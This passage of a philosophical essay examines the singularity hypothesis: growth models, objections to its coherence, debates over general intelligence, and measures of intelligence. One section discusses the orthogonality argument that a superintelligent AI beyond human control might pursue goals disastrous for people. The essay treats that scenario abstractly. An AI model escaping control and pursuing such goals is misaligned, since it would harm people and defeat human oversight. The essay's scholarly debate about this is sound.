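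Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the Extropian movement, had already separated these ideas in a conversation with Kurzweil, published as *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002). He distinguished a "wall" that blocks prediction, a runaway of superintelligent AI that leaves humans behind, and a "surge", a historically brief passage to a posthuman condition. He expected the surge, with different people at different stages of it at the same time. Kurzweil also favoured the surge, because he thought it needed only exponential growth, while a wall would require an infinite rate of change.

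Kurzweil then described an exchange with the roboticist Hans Moravec which shows that a small change in a mathematical model can turn finite growth into infinite growth. In the model, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil had assumed that computing power is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Leaving out constants, this gives dW/dt = W, and the solution is an exponential that is finite at every date. Moravec objected that inventions multiply one another's effects, so power should grow faster than knowledge does. If power grows as the square of W, then dW/dt = W², and the solution is W = 1/(T − t), which becomes infinite at the date T. Kurzweil concluded that the two results differ because of "a rather subtle difference in our assumptions". Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that truly singular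 growth is harder to achieve than models of this kind suggest.

More returned to the subject in *The Non-Singular Singularity* (2025), one of a series of essays analyzing the concept, and asked whether people could sustain accelerating change while avoiding an intelligence explosion and a prediction horizon. The question makes sense only if the three are distinct. This matters to S2 because someone who wants accelerating change might work hard to prevent the other two.

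One reader of More's essay doubted that change is accelerating at all. By the reader's figures, US productivity grew 110 per cent between 1950 and 1985 but only 79 per cent between 1985 and 2020. The reply posted under the essay conceded that recent decades do little to support a smooth exponential, and added that many enthusiasts expect a break in the trend instead. This distinction is fair, but people who expect a break cannot cite the trend as evidence for it.

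### Is an unpredictable future anything new?

The computer scientist Nick Szabo argued that the horizon sense of "singularity" doesn't identify anything special. If a singularity is a point past which nobody can predict, then the stock market is one continuous singularity, and so is most weather. Society has also gone through large, unforeseen changes before. Hardly anyone in the 1440s imagined a society in which most people could read, and few people in the early 1950s foresaw how sexual morals would change over the next two decades. Szabo thought that these were complex changes that developed over time, and that calling them singularities would add nothing. He also noted that the roboticist Rodney Brooks describes the singularity as a period, not a point, and asked why anyone should then keep the word.

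The comparison with weather is the weaker part of this objection. A forecaster who cannot say whether it will rain on a given day next July can still rule out minus forty degrees in London. Vinge's uncertainty has no such bounds, since it extends to whether there will be any people. Szabo's historical examples are harder to answer. A scribe in the 1440s could not have put bounds on the effects of printing, yet the world went through them one year at a time. Such examples suggest that a prediction horizon is a matter of degree. It also depends on who is predicting. Kurzweil told More that every change would be comprehensible to someone when it came, though possibly only to a superintelligence.

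The strong version of the horizon claim is false even in the case Yudkowsky used to illustrate it. A weak chess player cannot predict the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, but can predict very confidently that Deep Blue will win. Knowing a system's goal and how skilled it is at achieving that goal can be enough to predict the result. Singularitarians should welcome this correction. If nothing could be predicted about the world after a singularity, nobody would have reason to think that one action now would make that world better than another, and S2 would be pointless advice.

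### A trilemma

In 2023 an eliminativist, which here means someone who would drop the concept of a technological singularity altogether, set out a trilemma for Singularitarians in the journal *Philosophy and Technology*. A trilemma offers three options and tries to show that each is bad. The concept of a singularity must have a literal sense, a metaphorical sense or no sense, and the eliminativist argues that:

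1. Taken literally, a singularity is a mathematical artefact that turns up in theories but probably never in nature.
2. Taken metaphorically, the singularity is a hypothesis that the data do not favour over its rival.
3. If the concept has no sense, then S1 and S2 are meaningless.

The eliminativist explains the literal reading with 1/x and examples from physics. A rough formula for water spinning down a drain is s = c/r, where s is the water's speed, r is its distance from the centre, and c is a constant that depends on how fast the water was turning before someone pulled the plug. At the centre r is zero, so the formula gives an infinite speed. No water moves infinitely fast, so the formula must leave something out. Physicists tend to conclude the same about general relativity, which predicts infinite density at the centre of a black hole.

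The Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten reached a similar verdict in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, published by the university's CITP. He knew of no theoretical basis for expecting a literal singularity, and wrote that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano disputed the second point in a comment. Human population growth rose from 0.001 per cent a year to 0.01, then 0.1, then 1, and a percentage that keeps rising means growth faster than exponential. Christiano agreed that this could not go on forever, but thought most people would call the result a singularity if growth rates climbed much further before they stopped rising.

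Christiano's reply points to the flaw in the literal objection. The drain formula fails at the centre, but it correctly predicts that water speeds up as it approaches. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) goes further, suggesting that singularities, though absent from reality, "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". A model can hold over a very wide range before it breaks down, and a Singularitarian may need only the growth within that range.

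Unfortunately for the Singularitarian, the breakdown can also come early. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues found that world population since the year 1 had closely followed a hyperbola, a curve of the same family as 1/x. Somewhat mischievously, they extrapolated it to an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026. On such a curve the population doubles each time the remaining years halve, so it should have doubled between late 1992 and late 2009 and again by the spring of 2018, but it did not. Nielsen (2017), in *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future*, puts the singular date of his own fitted hyperbola at 2037 and finds that population began to leave the curve around 1950, 87 years before that date. The change of regime was a slowdown, and it came while the population was still about as large as anyone would have expected. If AI progress were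 following a hyperbola, we would have reason to expect fast growth for a while, but we could not infer from the curve whether the growth would last until machines far surpassed people.

Very few Singularitarians accept the literal reading. Kurzweil says that growth rates will remain finite, and Chalmers says that physics forbids the infinite case but that the process would be similar enough to make the name "not altogether inappropriate". The eliminativist calls Chalmers's position "quasi-literal" and insists that he choose, since he can't invoke the drama of infinity without also accepting that it is impossible. But Chalmers doesn't need infinity, because his definition of superintelligence, which he means literally, describes a finite gap between machines and people. Technical terms often begin as loose comparisons and then acquire their own definitions. Physicists, for example, can use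 the term "black hole" without either claiming that it is a hole or speaking in metaphors.

### S-curves and the Argument from Acceleration

The metaphorical reading takes a singularity to be some technological event or phase that radically transforms human life. In the eliminativist's account, Singularitarians who mean this rely on the Argument from Acceleration, which Amnon Eden and colleagues formulated in 2012:

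1. Technological progress has long been accelerating.
2. There are good reasons to think that it will keep accelerating for at least several more decades.
3. If it does, technology will radically transform our bodies, minds, societies and economies.
4. So this transformation is likely.

The evidence for the first two premises consists largely of exponential charts, such as the number of transistors on a chip. The eliminativist's reply comes from Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster, who holds that natural growth follows a logistic curve, or S-curve. Such a curve has the formula

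f(x) = L / (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀))),

where L is the ceiling, k sets how steep the curve is, and x₀ is the midpoint, where growth is fastest. Well before the midpoint, the curve is almost exactly exponential. After it, growth slows and the curve levels off just below L. A population of animals grows like this when it has plenty of food at first and then begins to run short.

Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, while another starts at 1 and follows an S-curve with the same initial growth and a ceiling of 1,000. After five years the exponential has reached 32 and the S-curve 31, a difference that ordinary measurement error would hide. After ten years they stand at 1,024 and 506, and after fifteen at 32,768 and 970. Someone with data for only the first five years could fit either curve and couldn't tell which forecast to believe. Philosophers say that such data underdetermine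 the hypothesis.

This criticism of the Argument from Acceleration is correct, and it is serious because the charts cannot establish the second premise. But the same data also underdetermine the S-curve's forecast, so the criticism is no reason to prefer that forecast. To break the tie, the eliminativist appeals to a natural law of logistic growth and says that exempting technology from it would be unjustified exceptionalism. Kurzweil does not exempt technology, however. He describes a succession of computing methods, each with its own S-curve, and a long series of S-curves can add up to an exponential. The logistic law describes animals in a fixed habitat, so it does not settle whether new computing methods will keep arriving, which is a question about engineering and physics.

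Everyone in this dispute agrees that growth must stop somewhere, so the height of the ceiling matters more than its existence. In the example above, if human-level ability stood at 10 on the scale, the S-curve would still level off almost a hundred times higher. Forecasters can't read the ceiling off early data, and Modis himself has conceded that the method has weaknesses. The eliminativist mentions that fitting programs tend to set the ceiling too low, an error that favours the eliminativist's side.

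In the trilemma, the eliminativist also wrongly treats the Argument from Acceleration as the only serious support for S1. Good and Chalmers offer an equally influential argument that does not rest on a trend. The eliminativist finds it hard to imagine such an alternative, yet quotes Good's version while discussing the literal reading. The argument has weaknesses, above all the thin support for the proportionality thesis, but the S-curve objection doesn't expose them. The objection shows at most that gains might shrink.

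### The chart that blows up in 2029

Kurzweil's best-known chart, "Countdown to Singularity", plots great events in the history of life and technology against the time that passed before the next one. One version uses a list that Modis compiled, which runs from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. Kurzweil described the acceleration as exponential. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, turned the gaps between events into a rate and found that an exponential fits badly and a hyperbola almost perfectly:

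y = 2.054 / (2029 − t),

where y is the number of milestones per year and t is the calendar year. The formula gives about one milestone per thousand years in the year 29 and one per century in 1829. In 2029 it divides by zero. Kurzweil had printed a graph of a mathematical singularity a few pages after a chart with the same shape, apparently without noticing the resemblance. The eliminativist concludes that he falls into the literal reading in spite of himself.

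The close fit (an R² of 0.999, where 1 would be perfect) is unimpressive because people list recent events in much finer detail than remote ones. If the gaps between the listed events are roughly proportional to how long ago they happened, the list will produce a hyperbola that goes to infinity not long after its author finished writing it. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber drew up another such list in *2006* (2007). Counting back from 2040 in lifetimes of about eighty years, he placed the spread of modern humans out of Africa 512 lifetimes earlier and the first writing 64 lifetimes earlier.

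The formula can also be checked against the years since Modis made his list. From 2000 to 2026, it implies between four and five new milestones, each comparable to the Industrial Revolution or the invention of agriculture. An enthusiast could probably name five candidates, and it would be hard to prove them wrong because there is no rule for what counts as a milestone. The lack of a rule also makes the list poor evidence of anything.

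Korotayev interprets 2029 as an inflection point, after which the pace of change will gradually slow, rather than as the date of an explosion. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, reject both interpretations. They show that the infinity comes from treating time as continuous. A model that moves forward in fixed steps adds a finite amount at each step, so it grows explosively but stays finite in 2029 and every later year. (The speed explosion is an exception only because its steps keep getting shorter.) The models also contain no limits on resources, so they cannot predict a slowdown either. The estimated date also depends on when the data were collected. Charlemagne, fitting a hyperbola to the figures available in 800, would have put the singularity 300 years ahead, and Napoleon would have put it about 30 years ahead. Bellina and colleagues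 conclude that a reliable estimate of the date is almost impossible.

Modis fits an S-curve to this history, Kurzweil an exponential and Korotayev a hyperbola, and each expects a different future. Researchers have also fitted different curves to world output. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* reports a hyperbolic pattern, but also cites Hanson's finding that three successive exponentials, for hunting, farming and industry, account for the record. The eliminativist is right that curves like these cannot support a forecast.

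According to Yudkowsky, an old Extropian document defined the Singularity as the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it begins to slow. On that definition, the turn towards slower change that Korotayev expects around 2029 would be the Singularity.

### Doing without the word

The eliminativist's last option is to say that "technological singularity" means nothing. The novelist Ken MacLeod's joke about a "rapture of the nerds" and the charge of pseudoscience both fit this view. The philosopher Karl Popper held that evidence must in principle be able to refute a scientific hypothesis. If S1 contains a nonsensical term, nothing could refute it, and the eliminativist concludes that researchers should stop looking for the right definition and turn to real problems.

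The trilemma gives little independent reason to accept this. A word with several incompatible senses is ambiguous, which can be fixed by saying which sense one means. The other two objections presuppose that S1 has a meaning, because nobody can show that an event probably never happens in nature, or that the data fail to support it, unless the description of the event makes sense. S1 can also be refuted when its defenders give dates, as Good's failed prediction shows.

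Eliminativism is more convincing as advice about vocabulary. Hanson proposed using "singularity" for any overwhelming departure from earlier trends, and counted the origin of brains and the rise of farming as examples. The eliminativist compared him to Humpty Dumpty, who made words mean whatever he liked, and asked why "departure from trends" would not do. That phrase would work perfectly well, and Bostrom lost nothing by dropping "singularity". The abstract of a recent philosophy talk, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, gives up the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable. It still defends the claim, which also doesn't need the word, that recursive self-improvement could quickly change AI systems' abilities in ways that matter for safety.

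A Singularitarian can restate S1 in the same spirit: AI systems will probably soon help to build better AI systems, in a rapid process that ends with machines far surpassing the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Under S2, people should then make sure that this process goes well. The eliminativist accepts that machines might exceed human intelligence, and that people can sensibly plan for the effects of AI without believing in a singularity. The remaining complaint is that Singularitarians explain one obscure term with others, such as "intelligence explosion" and "artificial general intelligence". The restated S1 is also open to this complaint, because it assumes that "intellectual tasks" have enough in common for a machine to surpass people at nearly all of them together.

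## Whether general intelligence is one thing

The restated S1 compares machines with people across nearly all intellectual tasks, and Chalmers's argument compares each machine with the one that designed it. Both comparisons need a sense of "more intelligent than" that applies to very different kinds of mind. Kelly, who attacked the expectation of superhuman machines in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, denies that such a sense exists. The New Atlantis summarizes his view as being that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

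Kelly is probably right about the dimensions, but his conclusion doesn't follow. Parcels also have several dimensions, and if one is longer and another is taller, which is bigger depends on how we measure size. But a parcel that is longer, wider and taller than another is bigger on any reasonable measure. Mathematicians call a ranking like this, which covers some pairs but not others, a partial ordering.

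Good's ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, so it ranks above them however those activities are weighted. S1, which says "virtually all", comes close to this standard. The comparison is harder for the machines engineers have built so far, which are better than people at some tasks and worse at others. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes Bostrom's remark that bats interpret sonar signals better than people and calculators outperform people in arithmetic. He thought a machine with enough general intelligence to "substitute for humans across the board" raised deeper issues.

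### Whether abilities rise together

If every ability rose and fell with the others, mixed cases would be rare. People show something like this pattern, since those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarize this tendency with a statistical factor called *g*, for general intelligence. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a debate in which the psychologist Steven Pinker denied that "superintelligence" was a coherent concept. Sarah Constantin replied that Pinker had defended the statistical validity of *g*, which accounts for a large fraction of the variation in people's test scores.

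Pinker could consistently hold both views, because *g* describes how people differ from one another and need not correspond to any single thing inside a person. Suppose a mind consists of 100 unrelated skills, and every test draws on a random 50. Any two tests will share about 25, so people's scores on them will correlate at about 0.5. A statistician would find a strong general factor, although nobody in this example has a general ability. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this point in 1916. The point matters to S1 because an engineer who found a single underlying capacity could improve every ability at once, while an engineer faced with 100 separate skills might have to improve them one by one.

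Thorstad (2024) says in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that Prinz and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn, who both contributed to the symposium on Chalmers's paper, doubted that general intelligence is a cogent concept. When Chalmers defended his argument for an explosion, he answered Prinz only on simulations and catastrophes. He took Nunn's main worry to be that AI would lack the culture on which human intelligence depends, and replied that designers could surround an AI system with other intelligent systems.

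Chalmers had, however, already addressed the general doubt in his original paper. He accepted that abilities which go together in people might not go together in machines, but pointed out that they need to do so only within some type of system that people can build. Deep Blue could play chess and do nothing else, but that is weak evidence about language models, whose developers train them on text about almost everything.

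### Specialists and generalists

Szabo thought the idea of an all-purpose intelligence conflicted with how a modern economy works. Machines had taken over intellectual work a piece at a time, first arithmetic, then logic, accounting and typesetting. Each of these operations had its own period of exponential growth, but intelligence in general did not. He argued that even if a general intelligence could exist, specialized machines would soundly beat it in the marketplace.

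The success of language models counts against this prediction, because customers now pay for a single model that writes code, translates and solves mathematical problems. Even if the prediction were right, it would not show that "general intelligence" is meaningless, since Szabo had to understand what a general machine would be to predict that it would lose in the market.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) offer a more technical version of the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that a system with limited capacity will usually do worse at any one task if it uses some of that capacity for unrelated tasks. Their example is AlphaFold, a program that set a new standard for predicting the shapes of proteins because its designers built it for that purpose. They conclude that an AI that predicts protein shapes should not also do the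 laundry. But they acknowledge that some large models already send each query to a specialized part of the network. A system made up of specialists could still surpass people at virtually all tasks, so S1 does not depend on the outcome of this dispute.

### A human brain in an octopus

In a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion, François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued that a mind solves the problems of a particular body in particular surroundings, and that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He suggested that a human brain in an octopus's body might never learn to control its limbs and might not survive more than a few days.

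Chollet also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. Suppose someone sees the binary digits 0, 0 and has to guess the next one. As many possible sequences continue with 1 as with 0, so every guessing strategy is right half the time when averaged over all of them.

Yudkowsky replied that the real world is nothing like this average because it is full of regularities, and the same ones turn up in many places. He argued that this is how brains that evolved on the savannah could work out how to reach the Moon. This is a good answer to the argument from the theorem, since most of the problems the theorem averages over have no pattern to learn. The octopus example still shows that a claim about intelligence is incomplete until someone specifies the range of environments.

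### LeCun and Hassabis

The best-known recent dispute about general intelligence began in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, a pioneer of machine learning, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that human intelligence only seems general to us. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that his main example was chess, which he said people play badly because their memory is too small to search through enough moves.

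Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree. But he held that brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines (idealized computers that can carry out any computation), and so could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He found it amazing that people who had evolved as hunter-gatherers had invented chess at all, along with science and the 747.

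Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, replied that with finite time and memory people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Some arithmetic supports them. Suppose someone must give a yes-or-no verdict based on ten yes-or-no facts. There are 1,024 combinations of facts, and therefore 2^1024 possible rules, a number with 309 digits. The great majority of these rules have no pattern, so a person could learn one only by memorizing nearly all of the 1,024 answers.

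LeCun is therefore right that people are not universal learners, and Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines doesn't show otherwise. A home computer from the 1980s would also be a universal machine if it had unlimited memory. It could run any program, but finding the right one would take intelligence. In *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism*, Rao (2021) had already objected to treating the generality of a universal computer as generality of intelligence.

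Hassabis's remark about inventing chess is a better argument. Goldfeder and colleagues write that a program far stronger than Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest human player, is not particularly difficult to create. But the people who create such programs have the same kind of brain as Carlsen. Humans are poor at searching through chess positions, so they built machines that do it well. Few of the patternless rules matter to anyone, and people have found ways around many of the limits that do matter.

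The dispute also has less bearing on S1 than LeCun's rhetoric suggests. In place of general intelligence, Goldfeder and colleagues propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and learn useful tasks that humans cannot. One such system need not master everything at once, but if its owners made thousands of copies and let each adapt to a different task, the copies together would meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. LeCun thinks people who expect human-level AI within a year or two are deluded, but this is a claim about timing.

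Hassabis and LeCun did not change their minds in 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that at Davos in January Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence. At Google's I/O conference later that year, he said humanity was standing in the foothills of the singularity and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was possible within five years. *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that LeCun was meanwhile arguing that current language models are not intelligent, because intelligence means solving new problems without prior training. Oriol Vinyals, a leader of Google's Gemini programme, said he would probably have called the current models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier.

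Others thought that AI had already reached general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describes a *Nature* commentary in which Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues concluded that some existing systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. Since both groups were judging nearly the same systems, much of their disagreement must be about the standard.

### Three attempts at a measure

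In 2007 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed a definition that applies to any mind whatever. They took intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- π is the agent, which here means any rule for choosing the next action in the light of what has happened so far.
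- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate. Each environment μ responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates the environment on a chosen computer, known as the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment receives. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million.

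The sum, Υ(π), is the agent's intelligence. Simple environments count for more, so an agent that can find simple patterns scores better than one that can't. This weighting avoids the result of the "no free lunch" theorem, where all agents do equally well on average because every environment counts the same. Every agent gets a number, so any two can be compared, however different.

Goldfeder and colleagues object that no finite system could be good at such a vast range of tasks. This would be a fair objection to a goal, but Legg and Hutter were proposing a measure, which can be useful even if no system can reach the top of its scale. A more practical problem is that no program can compute K(μ) for every environment, so nobody can calculate an agent's exact score.

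The choice of reference machine causes a deeper problem. A program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. The difference is at most the length of a translator between the two languages. Mathematicians can often ignore a fixed difference like this, but not here, because program length appears in the exponent of an environment's weight. If the translator is 100 bits long, the weight could change by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

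In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter concluded that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". They also proved that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some. For any agent, one can construct an environment that rewards exactly what this agent would do and punishes everything else. The comparison that worked for parcels therefore cannot rank agents across every possible environment, only across a narrower range, such as the tasks people care about.

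Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) starts from a narrower range of tasks. It defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a stated scope, taking into account its initial knowledge, its experience, and how far the tasks differ from those it has met before. If two programs begin with the same built-in knowledge and come to play chess equally well, but one needed a hundred million practice games and the other a thousand, the second is more intelligent by this definition. To test people and machines, Chollet devised puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

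This account keeps the main lesson of Chollet's 2017 essay, that it makes no sense to ask how intelligent a system is until someone has fixed the range of tasks. Chollet wanted to compare machines with people over a human range of tasks, and wrote that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense". Something can be general within limits, as a general store is without selling every kind of goods, though Goldfeder and colleagues call this a contradiction in terms. They also prefer to measure how fast a system learns useful tasks, but leave others to define "useful".

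*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores AI systems on ten equally weighted areas of ability from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, including mathematics, working memory, visual processing and the storage of new long-term memories. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) scored just under 60 per cent, but GPT-5 could still store almost nothing in long-term memory.

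Their definition is the easiest of the three to apply, and it suits Chalmers's first premise well, that people will create AI at the human level. But the scale ends at 100 per cent, so it cannot distinguish a system slightly better than an educated adult from one far better. Measuring progress towards superintelligence requires a scale that continues beyond the human level.

### Two systems, each better at half

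Suppose system X is better than system Y at half of all tasks and worse at the other half. The comparison that worked for parcels can't rank them, and although all three definitions can, the ranking depends on how one weights the tasks.

The Legg–Hutter measure can rank two agents differently depending on the reference machine. In an example with only two environments, agent X earns 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, while agent Y earns the reverse. If the shortest program for the first environment is 5 bits long and the shortest for the second is 10 bits long, X scores about 0.028 and Y about 0.004. On a reference machine that swaps the two lengths, Y wins by the same margin.

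Chollet's 2019 account would help to rank X and Y if X had needed far more practice than Y to become equally skilled. It wouldn't help if X also learned faster in its half of the tasks and Y in the other half. The ranking would then depend on how much each task matters, which Chollet's formula represents with a weight. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues would give both systems 50 per cent if X matched an educated adult in five of the ten areas and had no ability in the rest, and Y had the opposite profile. If mathematics counted for more than a tenth of the score, the system that could do mathematics would score higher.

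If a system counts as more intelligent when it is better at most tasks, no weights are needed, but a series of machines can each be more intelligent than the last and still end with the same scores as the first. Suppose there are 100 tasks, each scored from 0 to 99, and the first machine has a different score on each. Every new machine scores one point higher than its predecessor on 99 tasks but drops from 99 to 0 on the remaining one. The 100th successor then has exactly the same scores as the first machine.

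No engineer would accept losses like these, but developers sometimes make a model worse at one thing while making it better at another. Chalmers rules out such circles by assuming a single measure of intelligence. S1 avoids them by comparing every machine with a fixed standard, the best humans. It can therefore have a definite meaning even if there is no answer to whether X is more intelligent than Y.

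The idea that machines will reach a "human level" on a particular day is harder to defend if they surpass people at different tasks in different years. Hassabis and the *Nature* commentators can then disagree about whether machines have reached that level, even if both are right about what the machines can do.

### A charge of equivocation

Even if each sense of "intelligence" is clear enough by itself, an argument can go wrong by switching between them. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon made this charge in 2021 against a familiar argument for fearing AI:

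1. AI may become superintelligent, and people would then lose control of it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. So a superintelligent AI beyond human control might have goals that are disastrous for people.

Bostrom calls the second premise the orthogonality thesis. By "intelligence" he means skill at finding effective means to any end. Müller and Cannon accept that this instrumental intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, but they argue that the first premise needs general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals and change them. A system with that ability would look for rational and ethical coherence, so it might not keep its original goal. If "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, the conclusion doesn't follow. If it means the same thing in both, Müller and Cannon think at least one premise is false.

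Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, answer that some people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without any such self-examination. If general intelligence and dangerous goals can go together in people, it is hard to see why they could not in machines. A system might also be able to reflect on its goal and understand every argument against it without being inclined to give it up. Thorstad similarly notes that better moral reasoning would count against the orthogonality thesis only if the system also had suitable moral motivation.

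A more direct way for the Singularitarian to avoid equivocating is to use the instrumental sense of "intelligence" in both premises, though the first premise would still need evidence. Designing a better AI system requires finding means to an end. A researcher has to revise plans and drop unpromising lines of work, but doesn't have to question whether better AI is worth having. Bales and colleagues suggest replacing "superintelligence" with "supercapability", meaning great skill at the various tasks that are useful for gaining power. Müller and Cannon themselves grant that purely instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

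### From AI research to everything else

Chalmers's restated argument avoids much of the objection to general intelligence by replacing intelligence with any ability that can be used to increase itself. Bales and colleagues suggest skill at designing and training deep-learning systems as that ability. AI research also mixes tasks, such as writing code, choosing experiments and noticing mistakes, so one system could be better at half of them and another at the rest. But a natural way to compare the two is to see which builds the better AI researcher.

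An explosion in AI research skill would lead to superintelligence only if other intellectual abilities rose with it. Chalmers's formal condition is that research skill "loosely tracks" each of those abilities, meaning that for any level of the ability, there is a threshold of research skill above which every system exceeds that level.

The condition doesn't limit how much research skill must grow to produce a given gain in the other ability. Chalmers considers a case in which a hundredfold gain in that ability requires a thousandfold gain in research skill. If research skill grows by 10 per cent per generation, that would take 73 generations, compared with 49 for a hundredfold gain in research skill. If a millionfold gain were required, it would take 145 generations.

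The link can also be indirect, as with Chalmers's designer of happy systems, so an AI that does AI research but is very bad at medicine might still build a system that is very good at it. But the new system would need something to learn medicine from. Szabo had worked with programs that evolve their own solutions, and found that they learned well only where a computer could accurately simulate the problem. He wrote that in about twenty years the computer scientist John Koza had obtained about twenty useful inventions from such methods, mostly in electronic circuits, which are easy to simulate.

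Szabo was too pessimistic about learning without a simulator, since language models have learned a great deal from ordinary text. But text records what people have already found out, and a system that is to go far beyond them also needs a way to discover when it is wrong. A computer can check a circuit design or a formal proof quickly, but even a very good researcher can't speed up a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years. A Singularitarian whose argument starts from skill at AI research therefore has to show either that virtually all intellectual tasks can be checked quickly, or that better AI researchers would find substitutes for the slow experiments.

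## What "a thousand times more intelligent" could mean

Even if everyone agreed on how to rank people and machines by intelligence, the ranking wouldn't show how much more intelligent one was than another. Singularitarians often make claims about how much. Thorstad quotes the AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, whose minimum target is a level of intelligence "2–3 orders of magnitude greater than the human level", which means a hundred to a thousand times as much intelligence as a human has. Someone who accepts the ranking can still doubt that such multiples mean anything.

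### Order, distance and ratio

An ordinal scale, such as finishing places in a race, gives only an order. The runner who came second may have finished a hundredth of a second or ten minutes behind the winner.

On an interval scale, equal gaps represent equal differences in the thing measured. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) gives the example of degrees Celsius, where one more degree is always the same amount hotter. But the zero is arbitrary, so 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 68 and 50.

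On a ratio scale, zero means none of the quantity, so multiples make sense. A 20-metre rope is twice as long as a 10-metre rope in any unit.

Lewis argues that AI capability has no good interval scale, because every available measure tracks something related to capability but not capability itself. If that is right, capability has no ratio scale either, and "a thousand times more intelligent" has no definite meaning.

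Chalmers's comparison with a mouse has a similar problem. Suppose a mouse scores 1 on some test and the cleverest human scores 1,000. A superintelligence has to be as far above the human as the human is above the mouse. If "as far" means the same difference, the superintelligence needs a score of 1,999, about twice the human's, but if it means the same ratio, the score has to be 1,000,000.

A Singularitarian can interpret "a thousand times more intelligent" without numbers, as a claim about which tasks a mind can do. A mouse cannot follow any part of a legal argument, however long it has, and a machine may be able to do work that no human could follow. This claim requires only a ranking of minds. But a claim that progress is accelerating requires more than a ranking, because it compares the size of one gain with the size of the next.

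### One chess program, three growth curves

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord uses chess to illustrate the problem. Researchers usually track chess programs by their Elo ratings. These ratings are based on a model that gives each player a strength, where the odds of A beating B are A's strength divided by B's. The Elo rating is the logarithm of this strength, scaled so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

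Suppose that a program starts level with a certain human player and gains 100 points a year while the human stays the same. Ignoring draws, the figures are:

| Years | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The program's Elo rating rises steadily and its odds of winning grow exponentially, while its chance of winning rises by less each year. All the columns are correct, and they rank the program's yearly versions in the same order. After twelve years the program is a thousand times better measured by odds, but nothing about chess makes the odds the true measure of ability and the rating a distortion of it.

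Ord points out that papers describe chess programs as improving only linearly, in contrast to AI in other fields, when they could equally well say exponentially. Progress in AI generally can also show increasing returns on one natural scale and diminishing returns on another, and researchers seldom discuss which scale is better. Chalmers had noticed that taking logarithms could break his argument, and he hoped that ordinary judgements of intelligence would pick out the right measure. The chess case makes this hard to believe, since ratings and odds are both acceptable measures by ordinary judgement.

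### What survives a change of scale

Ord also shows that one kind of growth does not depend on this choice of measure. Growth is singular if it would pass every finite level before some finite date. He calls two measures similar if, whenever one grows without bound, the other does too, as with a quantity and its logarithm. Growth that is singular on one measure is singular on every similar measure.

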